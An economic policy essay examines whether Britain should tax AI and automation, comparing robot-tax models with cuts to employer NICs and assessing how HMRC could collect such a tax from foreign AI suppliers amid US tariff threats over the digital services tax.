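Suppose the employee would do the job for the £28,720 they currently take home and would otherwise be out of work. If Britain didn't tax wages, the firm could hire them for that amount. Because Britain does tax wages, the firm compares the price of the software with the £39,500 it costs to employ them.

Taxes on wages change the firm's decision only if the software costs between £28,720 and £39,500. The firm would buy the software at £15,000 and keep the employee at £45,000, with or without the taxes. At £35,000, the firm saves £4,500 by switching, but Britain has replaced work that cost £28,720, excluding those taxes, with a service that costs £35,000. If the supplier is abroad, the country as a whole is £6,280 worse off.

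For the solicitor on £100,000, the range is about £68,550 to £114,250. The taxes can therefore distort decisions about well-paid staff more than those about clerks.

These losses depend on what the worker does next. If they soon find equally productive work, Britain loses very little. If AI prices are falling, the tax may only bring forward a replacement that would have happened anyway. If prices fell 30% a year, £39,500 software would cost less than £28,720 within a year. But models also improve, and new services that can do harder jobs may keep entering the range from above.

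### Why economists usually oppose taxes on machines

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government shouldn't tax the things that firms use to make other things. Their argument can be told with bread:

1. A tax on ovens leads some bakeries to keep worse ovens and use more staff, so the country gets fewer loaves from the same people and materials.
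2. A tax on bread can raise the same money while leaving each bakery to choose its cheapest method.
3. The country then has more bread, and the government can adjust its other taxes so that nobody is worse off than under the oven tax.

AI that a firm uses to prepare invoices is an input to production, like a bakery's oven. Korinek and Lockwood advise exempting business use for this reason, and their reasoning holds even though every other tax also causes some harm.

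However, the theorem requires that the government be able to tax every good and every kind of work at its own rate. If AI hurt payroll clerks and helped electricians, the government would need to tax a clerk on £35,000 less than an electrician on the same salary, but British income tax treats them identically. The theorem also assumes that firms earn no rents, or that the government taxes those rents fully, which is doubtful if a few companies dominate AI.

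### The case for a small tax on robots

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) analyse what happens when the government can see people's incomes but not their type of work. Their model has routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. "Robots" means any technology with these two effects, so the word could cover software. People choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it later.

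The government wants to support routine workers, but anyone with the same income can claim the same support. A solicitor on £100,000 could earn a £25,000 clerk's income by working a day and a quarter a week. If support for people on £25,000 is too generous, some solicitors will cut their hours to get it. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two occupations, so a solicitor would have to work longer to match the clerk's income and would gain less from cutting hours. The government can then help clerks more.

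In the December 2020 version of the paper, the best robot tax for the United States is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. It then falls to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before robots became cheap have retired by then. A permanent tax would weaken the incentive for younger people, who can still choose other kinds of work, to do so.

On the £15,000 AI service, a 5.1% tax would be £765 and a 2.2% tax would be £330, far too little to save the £35,000 job. If Britain took as long to introduce an AI tax as it took to introduce the digital services tax, the AI tax would begin in 2029, when the model's rate has fallen to 2.2%. The plan also requires a government to keep its promise to end the tax, even though at every later date it could help routine workers by breaking that promise.

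Rebelo and colleagues also reject the argument that robots should be taxed to replace lost wage taxes. In their model, automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no shortfall to make up. The OBR's scenario gives the opposite result largely because it holds GDP constant while the wage share falls. Rebelo and colleagues' model therefore supports a small tax to help particular workers, but it is of little use in deciding what a government short of money should do.

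Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar answer with fewer assumptions about how robots and people divide the work. They still assume that markets are competitive, that everyone faces the same income tax schedule, and that robot makers employ no workers directly. The size of the tax depends mainly on how much robots change wages at different points in the income distribution. Earlier American research found that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

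Their April 2022 draft puts the best tax at between 3.78% and 6.42%. The published version puts it at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to the MIT news office article *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best rate may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot has less effect on inequality.

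These rates are based on evidence about industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, so they can't be applied directly to chatbots. They are still a useful check on proposals for a tax large enough to save jobs. Neither paper supports the £24,500 levy that would make the £15,000 service as expensive as the employee.

In a newer model, from *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), the best long-run robot tax is zero at the paper's baseline estimate of how easily machines replace unskilled workers, because the lost investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. A higher consumption tax raises total welfare the most, provided the government gives the extra revenue to the workers who lose out.

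### The claim that American tax causes too much automation

The best-known evidence that tax pushes firms to automate is Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimate that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax reform of 2017. About half of the fall came from more generous deductions for investment.

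"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" calculates that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Workers and investors respond to tax about equally strongly in its estimates, but the labour rate is lower because imperfect labour markets already keep employment too low, and a tax on wages reduces it further.

One argument for an automation tax concerns jobs that a machine does only slightly more cheaply than a person. When a firm saves £500 by replacing an employee who costs £39,500, the economy gains almost nothing in productivity. If the employee then stays out of work, the country loses what they would have produced. In that case, a tax that prevented the replacement would avoid a loss much larger than the saving it gave up.

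| Reform | Change in employment | Change in labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Best taxes on labour and capital, no automation tax | +4.02% | +0.78 points |
| Automation tax of 10.15%, other taxes unchanged | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
| Automation tax of 12.9%, capital tax cut from 10% to 8.39% | +1.59% | +2.44 points |

With the 10.15% tax, firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15%. In the British example, the software would have to cost less than about £35,500 to replace the £39,500 employee. The £15,000 service costs far less than that, so the firm would still automate.

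The first row matters most for the Treasury. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, an automation tax is a substitute for better taxes on labour and capital. Once the government sets those taxes correctly, there is no reason for an automation tax, and employment rises by more than three times as much as it does with the automation tax alone. The gain in overall welfare is still modest, equivalent to 0.38% of consumption.

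Critics dispute that marginal automation achieves so little. Using the example of supermarket self-checkout machines, Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that this view leaves out the other useful work staff can do when they no longer have to work the tills. The objection is strong when the shop is short of staff, but weak when the shop lays workers off in a town with few jobs.

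*Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* objects to the word "bias". American law favours capital compared with a pure income tax, which would tax wages and investment returns alike, but penalises it compared with a pure consumption tax, which would leave ordinary returns untaxed. The objection to the word is right, but Acemoglu and colleagues ask which rates would do least harm, rather than measuring bias against either standard. Their answer depends on how strongly investors respond to tax.

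Britain probably also taxes wages more heavily than new equipment. The OBR's average rate of 27% on profits overstates the tax on a new machine, because full expensing cuts corporation tax on an ordinary return to close to zero, before any tax on shareholders. The main reason for caution about applying the American figures to Britain is that investors can move money out of Britain more easily than out of the much larger American economy. The best tax on capital is lower when capital is more mobile, so Britain's light tax on new equipment may be nearer the right level than America's. In that case, the bias against hiring in Britain would come more from the tax on wages than from the treatment of machines.

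### Lost customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a different case for a tax, which would hold even if Britain taxed workers and software equally. When a firm dismisses workers, they have less to spend, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other firms. Suppose ten equal firms together lose £10,000 when one of them cuts a job. The firm that made the cut bears £1,000 of the loss and ignores the other £9,000. The proposed tax would charge it that amount.

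The logic is sound, but the £10,000 is very hard to estimate because shareholders spend some of the extra profit, customers spend what they save from lower prices, and the worker may find another job. If spending is too low across the whole country, the Bank of England can cut interest rates without knowing which firm automated what. Setting the tax requires knowing this, although the paper suggests that firms' records of AI purchases may make the information easier to get.

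### AI that helps workers

Most models of a robot tax assume that machines hurt lower-paid workers and help higher-paid ones, but AI may do the reverse. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, divide workers into cognitive and manual, and assume that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to that of manual workers.

While cognitive workers earn much more than manual workers, AI narrows inequality by lowering their pay and makes redistribution easier, so the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery. Once AI has lowered their pay so far that they begin to consider manual jobs, the government should instead tax AI and subsidise manual work. A basic income doesn't change either result.

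The model gives a direction for the tax but no rate, and its two types of worker can't represent a labour market in which AI helps a senior solicitor and replaces a trainee. The Treasury could still use it to decide what to watch, which is how pay in jobs exposed to AI compares with pay in manual jobs. Advertised salaries in highly exposed British occupations fell by 6.3%, to roughly £44,000, which is probably still well above what most manual jobs pay. On this evidence, Britain hasn't reached the point at which Growiec and colleagues would start taxing AI.

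If AI helps some workers and replaces others, the government could also tax the pay of those it helps. Suppose AI raises an engineer's pay from £50,000 to £60,000 and reduces an administrator's from £35,000 to £30,000. A £5,000 transfer would restore the administrator's old pay and still leave the engineer £5,000 better off. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows that, in its model, such a tax can always leave both groups at least as well off as before, because AI increases total output. The rate has to be higher when AI displaces more workers for each one it helps, and it has to change as AI improves.

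In practice HMRC couldn't tell which part of the engineer's salary was due to AI, so the nearest equivalent is a more progressive income tax. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work by Kleven and Zidar that reaches this conclusion about automation in general. But a more progressive income tax would widen the tax wedge on high earners, for whom it is already widest.

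An AI tax can easily penalise tools that make employees more productive. Suppose a firm gives a £35,000 employee a £2,000 AI assistant. A 10% tax on AI adds £200 to the cost of employing them with the assistant. It would add £1,500 to the cost of an AI service that replaced them, so the tax still favours keeping the employee, but it also discourages the firm from buying the assistant. Spencer Bastani told Transformer that a tool which raises someone's productivity and salary also raises the tax they pay. An AI tax that discouraged firms from using the tool would put that revenue at risk.

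*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* separates AI software from hardware such as robots and computing equipment, because taxing one has different effects from taxing the other. A tax on warehouse robots may fall mostly on technology that replaces people, but a tax on computing would also fall on technology that helps people do their jobs.

Korinek and Lockwood mention one exception to their advice against taxing machines. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have argued that taxes on technology that displaces labour could steer inventors towards tools that help workers, so long as labour hasn't already lost most of its value. A British tax alone would probably have little effect on what inventors develop, since most leading AI developers are American or Chinese and design their products for a much larger market. It could still influence which products British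 firms buy.

### Taxing AI or cutting NICs

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin et al., 2026) defines a robot tax as one that restores neutrality by bringing the tax rate on automated work close to the rate on human work. But the government can also restore neutrality by cutting the tax on human work, and the paper's list of robot taxes includes payroll tax reform.

An AI tax would need a rate of 38% to remove the whole bias against the £35,000 employee, because it would have to raise the cost of the software from £28,720 to the employee's £39,500. The same rate would add £760 to the cost of the £2,000 assistant. Abolishing employer NICs would reduce the employee's cost to £35,000 and remove about two-fifths of the wedge, without changing the assistant's price or requiring a definition of AI.

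A general cut in NICs has two weaknesses besides its cost. If employers pass the saving on as higher pay, as the IFS assumes, the cost of hiring a worker relative to using software doesn't change. And if the government funded the cut by raising VAT, it would undo part of the benefit, because workers pay VAT when they spend their wages and would need higher take-home pay to be as well off as before. The swap would narrow the tax wedge only to the extent that pensioners, shareholders and others who don't live on wages paid the extra VAT. Taxing rents or capital gains would be a better way to fund the cut.

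Cutting taxes on wages could also leave less money for people who have already lost their jobs. In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, a lower tax on unskilled wages raises total welfare but can make displaced workers worse off, probably largely because the model funds their support from whatever tax revenue is left.

These problems are a reason to prefer a narrower cut in employer NICs. Employers already pay no NICs on most staff under 21, but few graduates are that young, and AI looks most likely to affect junior professional hiring. The government could extend the relief to people in their first few years of work. Much of the money would go to employers who would have hired the same people anyway, but the extension would cost far less than a cut for everyone. Progress instead suggests a tax credit for people in work, with the most help for low earners. The credit would go straight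 to workers, so they wouldn't rely on employers to pass on a saving.

The case for an AI tax is strongest if the government can't afford to reduce NICs or has promised not to raise the taxes that would pay for it. Even then, the research supports a rate between zero and about 10%, and the top of that range comes from an American model of a tax only on machines that take over a person's task. Faivre and Cen cite a study suggesting that South Korea's cut in tax relief for automation equipment may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs, but Britain couldn't use the same method on AI subscriptions. A general tax on tokens or computing would fall on AI that assists workers as well as AI that replaces them, so its rate should be lower still.

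## Whether Britain could collect an AI tax on its own

Britain could probably collect a modest tax on what its businesses pay for AI, even when the supplier is American and the computers are abroad. HMRC already makes British firms account for VAT on foreign services, and an AI tax could work the same way. A tax based on tokens or computing would be much harder to check, and any tax that fell mainly on American companies could provoke the United States.

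### A £15,000 subscription from an American supplier

Suppose a London accountancy firm pays an American company £15,000 a year to use its AI model. The firm sends a client's invoices to the model, which runs in a Norwegian data centre and returns the results to London. The British government wants to collect 10% of the price, or £1,500.

Corporation tax would cover little of the profit from this sale. Under the US-UK tax treaty, Britain can tax an American company's trading profits only if they come from a permanent place of business in Britain. The supplier may have a London sales office, but that office would usually earn only a small part of the profit.

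The new tax could fall on any of three businesses. The owner of the data centre can measure the computing but may not know that the customer is in London. The American supplier knows who the customer is and how much it used, but may have no British office or bank account through which HMRC could collect the tax. The accountancy firm is easy for HMRC to pursue but knows only what its bill shows. Irwin and colleagues would charge their token tax at the point of sale and have the cloud company keep the records, so in this example all the evidence would be outside Britain.

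HMRC could check a tax on the price by comparing the firm's invoice with its bank payments and accounts, but it would need the supplier's usage logs to check a token count. Electronic VAT invoices become mandatory in April 2029, according to Travers Smith's *Tax* (2026). They should make domestic sales of AI easier to check but may help less with foreign ones.

### When nobody sells the AI separately

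If a firm downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, there is no sale of AI to tax. HMRC can see that the firm bought a server, but the same server might also store its payroll records. Only the firm's logs would show how much AI work it did.

This gap matters more at high tax rates. With a 10% tax, the subscription would cost £16,500, and the firm would avoid the tax by running its own model only if that cost less. At 38%, the rate that would remove the whole tax bias against a £35,000 employee, the subscription would cost £20,700, and many more firms would save money by running their own models. Those with the largest AI bills would probably switch first, because they could spread the cost of engineers over more work.

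AI inside other software causes a different problem, because the tax could apply to the whole product or only to the tokens used in it. Suppose the firm buys an accounting package for £20,000, and the package's maker spends £2,000 of that on tokens. A 10% tax on the package would raise £2,000, while a 10% tax on the tokens would raise £200.

HMRC can collect the £200 from a British maker when the maker buys the tokens. A German rival would buy its tokens in Germany, pay no British tax on them and sell a similar package in London. To treat the two equally, HMRC would have to ask the German company how much AI went into its product. A tax on the whole package would remove the need to ask, but it would also fall on the £18,000 that paid for other things.

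### What HMRC could measure

Each possible tax base has something that officials could measure today and something they would have to judge.

| Tax base | Measurable today | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Payments for products sold as AI | Whether ordinary software with a few AI features counts, and where one system ends and another begins |
| Robot | Physical machines that firms buy and record as assets | Whether a self-checkout till is a robot, and whether software can be one |
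| Token | The number on the supplier's bill | How to compare models that split text differently, and which tokens a multinational used in Britain |
| Compute | Chips and hours of use, from the data centre's records | How much of a shared machine's work was AI, and how much was for British customers |
| Displaced job | Redundancies and falls in payroll | Whether AI caused them |

Participants in a discussion reported by the accounting firm KPMG were sceptical about taxing robots as if they were workers. Modern AI combines several layers of software, data from different places and human oversight, so it is hard to say how much value one "robot" created.

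The price paid is easier to measure than anything in the table, but HMRC would still have to decide which invoices were for AI. A supplier could rename its AI assistant a "document service". The government could reduce disputes by taxing only direct access to large models, not the software that other companies build with them. Most businesses would then know whether they owed the tax, but the German software maker would still escape it.

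### How VAT reaches foreign suppliers

VAT already has a method that would cover most of the accountancy firm's case, called the *reverse charge*. When a British business buys certain services from abroad, the law treats the buyer as if it had made the sale itself, as Withers' *VAT Registration* (2026) explains. The firm could declare the £1,500 of AI tax on its VAT return, and the American supplier wouldn't have to do anything. The firm could reclaim the VAT but not the AI tax.

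The rules are more complicated for smaller businesses. A business generally has to register for VAT once its taxable sales pass £90,000 over 12 months, and services it buys from abroad under the reverse charge count towards that total. A designer with £80,000 of sales who buys £15,000 of AI services from abroad has therefore passed the threshold, perhaps without realising it.

The October Budget changes the reverse charge. From April 2027 it will apply only if the British customer is registered for VAT, Amdor and colleagues report. If the customer isn't registered, the foreign supplier may have to register and charge the VAT itself. Overseas suppliers currently have no minimum threshold, so even small sales could require registration. Suppliers will also need evidence of which customers are registered.

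Registered businesses could pay an AI tax themselves, while foreign suppliers add it to everyone else's bill. Foreign companies already charge VAT this way on household subscriptions. When someone in Leeds pays £20 a month for an American chatbot, £3.33 of it should go to HMRC as VAT.

Some small foreign suppliers would probably fail to register. The Budget also has a partial solution to this, which is to make a few large intermediaries responsible for more of other people's VAT. From October 2027 online marketplaces will have to collect VAT on many sales that British businesses make through them, and from January 2028 some large taxi operators will owe it on the whole fare. An app store could collect an AI tax for small developers in the same way, but not for those who sell directly.

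### The Digital Services Tax

The Digital Services Tax (DST) is Britain's closest existing model for a tax on foreign AI suppliers. It takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. According to Quinn, in *They're trying to make a quick buck*, it applies only to groups with more than £500m of worldwide revenue from digital activities, including more than £25m from British users. A company can owe the tax even if it makes no profit in Britain.

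Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026) reports that 28 companies paid the digital services tax (DST) in 2024-25, when it raised £808m, and 32 paid it in 2025-26. The DST is cheap to run because so few companies pay it. The National Audit Office found in 2022 that HMRC had not identified any non-compliance but couldn't yet be sure it had found every company that owed the tax. The audit office expected enforcement to be hardest against groups with no physical presence in Britain.

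Large AI suppliers with British offices and government contracts would probably comply with a similar tax. A small foreign company selling cheap access to an open model would have less to lose by ignoring it, but a revenue threshold would exempt most companies of that size.

TaxWatch notes that the DST does not cover cloud services. A subscription to an AI model does not clearly count as search, social media or a marketplace either, so the accountancy firm's supplier probably owes no DST on the £15,000. A chatbot that searches the web for its answers may come closer to counting as search.

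In September 2026 campaigners and trade unionists urged ministers to extend the digital services tax to AI companies. Their letter, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), also asked for a higher rate, in line with countries such as Spain and Austria. They expect the existing tax to raise more than £5bn over this parliament.

If ministers extended the tax at its present rate, the government would collect £300 on the £15,000 subscription. A 5% fall in revenue from income tax and NICs would cost the government £26bn. To raise that much from the tax, it would need AI suppliers to have about £1.3tn of British revenue a year, or roughly 40% of GDP.

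### The American response

Donald Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over digital taxes. The May 2025 trade deal between Britain and the United States left the DST unchanged, but in April 2026 Trump said he would probably put "a big tariff on the UK" if Britain kept it. Quinn reports that Trump said the tariff would equal or exceed what Britain collected from the tax.

In June Trump raised the threatened tariff to 100%. Reports differ on which countries he was threatening. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes a threat to EU countries planning new taxes, while Ingham (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*, describes a threat to any country that imposes such a tax, which would include Britain. The difference hardly mattered by August, when the Trump administration was pressing Britain directly and warning that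 the 100% tariff was "not a bluff", according to Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*.

Judging by that headline, the British government had softened its position. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported that, days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats had also tried to reassure American officials that he would not target their technology companies. But the tax was apparently still in force at 2% in early December 2026.

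Britain has been willing to accept some friction with the United States. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that Britain kept its digital services tax (DST) and banned under-16s from social media in June, despite American objections to both. But a new AI tax would be harder to defend than the DST, because Trump could threaten tariffs before Parliament voted on it, whereas the DST was already in place when he returned to office.

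American officials complain that digital taxes discriminate against American companies. TaxWatch's *Donald Trump claims the UK’s Digital Services Tax overwhelmingly targets US tech* (2025) disputes this on the grounds that nearly 40% of the companies subject to the DST have their headquarters outside the United States. But the number of companies is a poor guide to who pays most of the tax, because five companies paid about 90% of it in the first year. An AI tax on suppliers could be even more concentrated, since most leading models come from the United States and China.

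The United States can also put pressure on Britain by restricting access to AI models, an option it didn't have with search engines. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and British users lost access for three weeks. The stated reason was national security, not tax, and Anthropic also withdrew access from Americans. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain can no longer take access to the best models for granted. The IMF has found that even moderate disruption to that access could cause large losses of output.

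American suppliers seem unlikely to cut off British customers over a 2% tax, because doing so would cost them far more than the tax. Tariffs are the more realistic danger. If Trump imposed a tariff that matched what Britain collected, the Treasury would keep its revenue, but British exporters and their American customers would pay at least as much as AI suppliers did.

### Profits that stay abroad

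A tax on profits would be less likely to single out American companies, but Britain can't tax profits that arise elsewhere. Ieong and colleagues, writing for the Windfall Trust, treat this as one of the main ways AI could reduce tax revenue. They simulate an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under six scenarios.

In the simulation, total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the best scenario and up to 15% lower in the worst. The worst fall is up to 28% once the cost of supporting displaced workers is included. A 15% loss would be about £197bn a year at Britain's current receipts, much more than the £121bn in the OBR's scenario for 2075-76. The simulation isn't a forecast, and Britain isn't an average OECD country, but the results suggest that the OBR's figure is far from a worst case.

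Whether Britain can tax a company's profit depends more on where the company earns or books it than on where it has its headquarters. Britain taxes the profits of American companies' British subsidiaries, so Ieong and colleagues overstate its problem when they say that governments lose their taxing rights entirely when profits go to companies with headquarters abroad.

The loss also depends on the supplier's prices. If the American company makes £5,000 of profit on the £15,000 subscription, Britain loses £1,250 of corporation tax that a British supplier would have paid. At the £35,000 monopoly price considered earlier, the company's profit would be £25,000 and Britain would lose £6,250.

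### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax makes it less profitable to move income to low-tax countries, but it doesn't bring much of that income to Britain. The tax, part of a 2021 OECD deal, requires large multinationals to pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. Suppose an AI supplier makes a £100m profit from British customers and books it in a country that charges 5%. The minimum tax adds £10m, which goes to that country if it has its own top-up tax, and otherwise usually to the country where the group is based. If the supplier had booked the profit in Britain, the Treasury would have collected £25m.

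The minimum tax benefits Britain indirectly, by giving the supplier less reason to book its profit in the low-tax country instead of Britain. It cuts the tax saving from doing so from 20 percentage points to 10.

Even that effect is weaker for American companies, because the G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to exempt American-owned groups from the rules that let other countries top up the tax on their foreign profits. Lacey (2026), in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, accuses Trump and his allies of trying to weaken the deal, and treats this as a reason for Britain to keep the DST.

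Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that represents multinationals, draws the opposite conclusion from the same decade of reform. It argues that new international rules and changes in American law have changed how much tax digital companies pay, so the government should ask whether it still needs the DST. The Windfall Trust accepts that tax avoidance used to be worse, but says the largest digital multinationals still pay tax at rates well below the OECD's average statutory rate of 20.2%. If that is right, the reforms have weakened the case for a separate digital tax but not removed it.

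### Taxing British buyers

Supporters of an AI tax can rightly cite the reverse charge as proof that Britain has the legal power to tax its own businesses without a treaty or a foreign company's help. In most cases, Britain could also collect a tax on the price of AI without either. Collection would be harder if a bank's New York head office bought AI for all its staff. If the London office is a branch of the same company, there may be no separate British purchase to tax. HMRC would have to estimate London's share, perhaps from the number of employees with accounts.

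Taxing buyers might not prevent a dispute with Washington either. In October, techUK's *Global Tech & Trade Policy Update* said that the government reportedly planned to extend the BBC licence fee to streaming services. Although households would pay the charge, the US State Department objected that such measures discriminate against American companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump Threatens UK Tariffs Over Proposed Netflix Tax*. HeadTopics summarises other outlets' news by machine, so the article is weak evidence of exactly what the State Department said.

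The comparison is imperfect because the licence fee funds a British broadcaster that competes with American streaming companies, while an AI tax could go to the Treasury and apply equally to British suppliers. Trump could still call the tax discriminatory, but that claim would be harder to defend.

Taxing buyers also wouldn't deal with Ansell's concern that British users could pay a tax their foreign rivals avoid. The damage to British users would depend on how much they spend on AI. For a London law firm with £10m of fees and £200,000 of AI costs, a 10% tax would be £20,000, or 0.2% of its fees. Few clients would switch to a New York firm over that. If the firm's AI costs rose to £2m, the tax would be 2% of its fees, or a tenth of its profit if its margin were 20%.

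The government could refund the tax on work for foreign clients, as it effectively does with VAT on exports. If 40% of the law firm's fees came from abroad, the firm might get back 40% of its AI tax. The refund would help British firms compete overseas, but not against a New York firm that used untaxed AI to advise clients in London.

### What an international agreement would need

A token tax would require governments to agree on how to count tokens, which country gets the money when a customer works in several, and who audits the suppliers. They would also need a minimum rate, or one country could attract AI users by charging almost nothing. The United States would have to take part for the audits to work well, because many of the suppliers' records are there.

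The other part of the OECD's 2021 deal, Pillar One, would let countries tax some of the profits of the largest and most profitable multinationals according to where their customers are. The talks are years behind schedule, and Tax Justice UK blames the American government for derailing them. Even if Pillar One took effect, it would not apply to an AI company with huge sales but little profit.

The campaigners behind the September letter want Britain to support *unitary taxation* in the continuing talks on a United Nations tax convention. This system treats a multinational as one business and divides its profit among countries according to where it operates. If an AI group made £10bn in profit worldwide and Britain's share was 5%, Britain could tax £500m and collect £125m at its current 25% rate, wherever the group had booked the profit. This would solve much of the offshore profit problem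 without requiring a definition of AI, but it needs even wider agreement than Pillar One.

The G7 and G20 are closer to discussing AI, but not a tax on it. John Healey's offer to open the AI Economics Institute to other G7 countries concerns evidence. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report, Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to reach an AI "pact" on common safety standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. The pact would need approval from both the United States and China. No government appears to have formally proposed a token tax in any of these talks.

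A smaller group of countries could start taxing AI without the United States. Italy and Malaysia have already expanded their digital taxes, and France and Poland are considering it, according to Tax Justice UK. If several European governments taxed AI at the same rate, London firms would still be at a disadvantage to firms in New York, but no longer to firms in Paris or Milan. The group could also accept a single audit of each supplier, which AI companies might tolerate more easily than a separate audit for every country.
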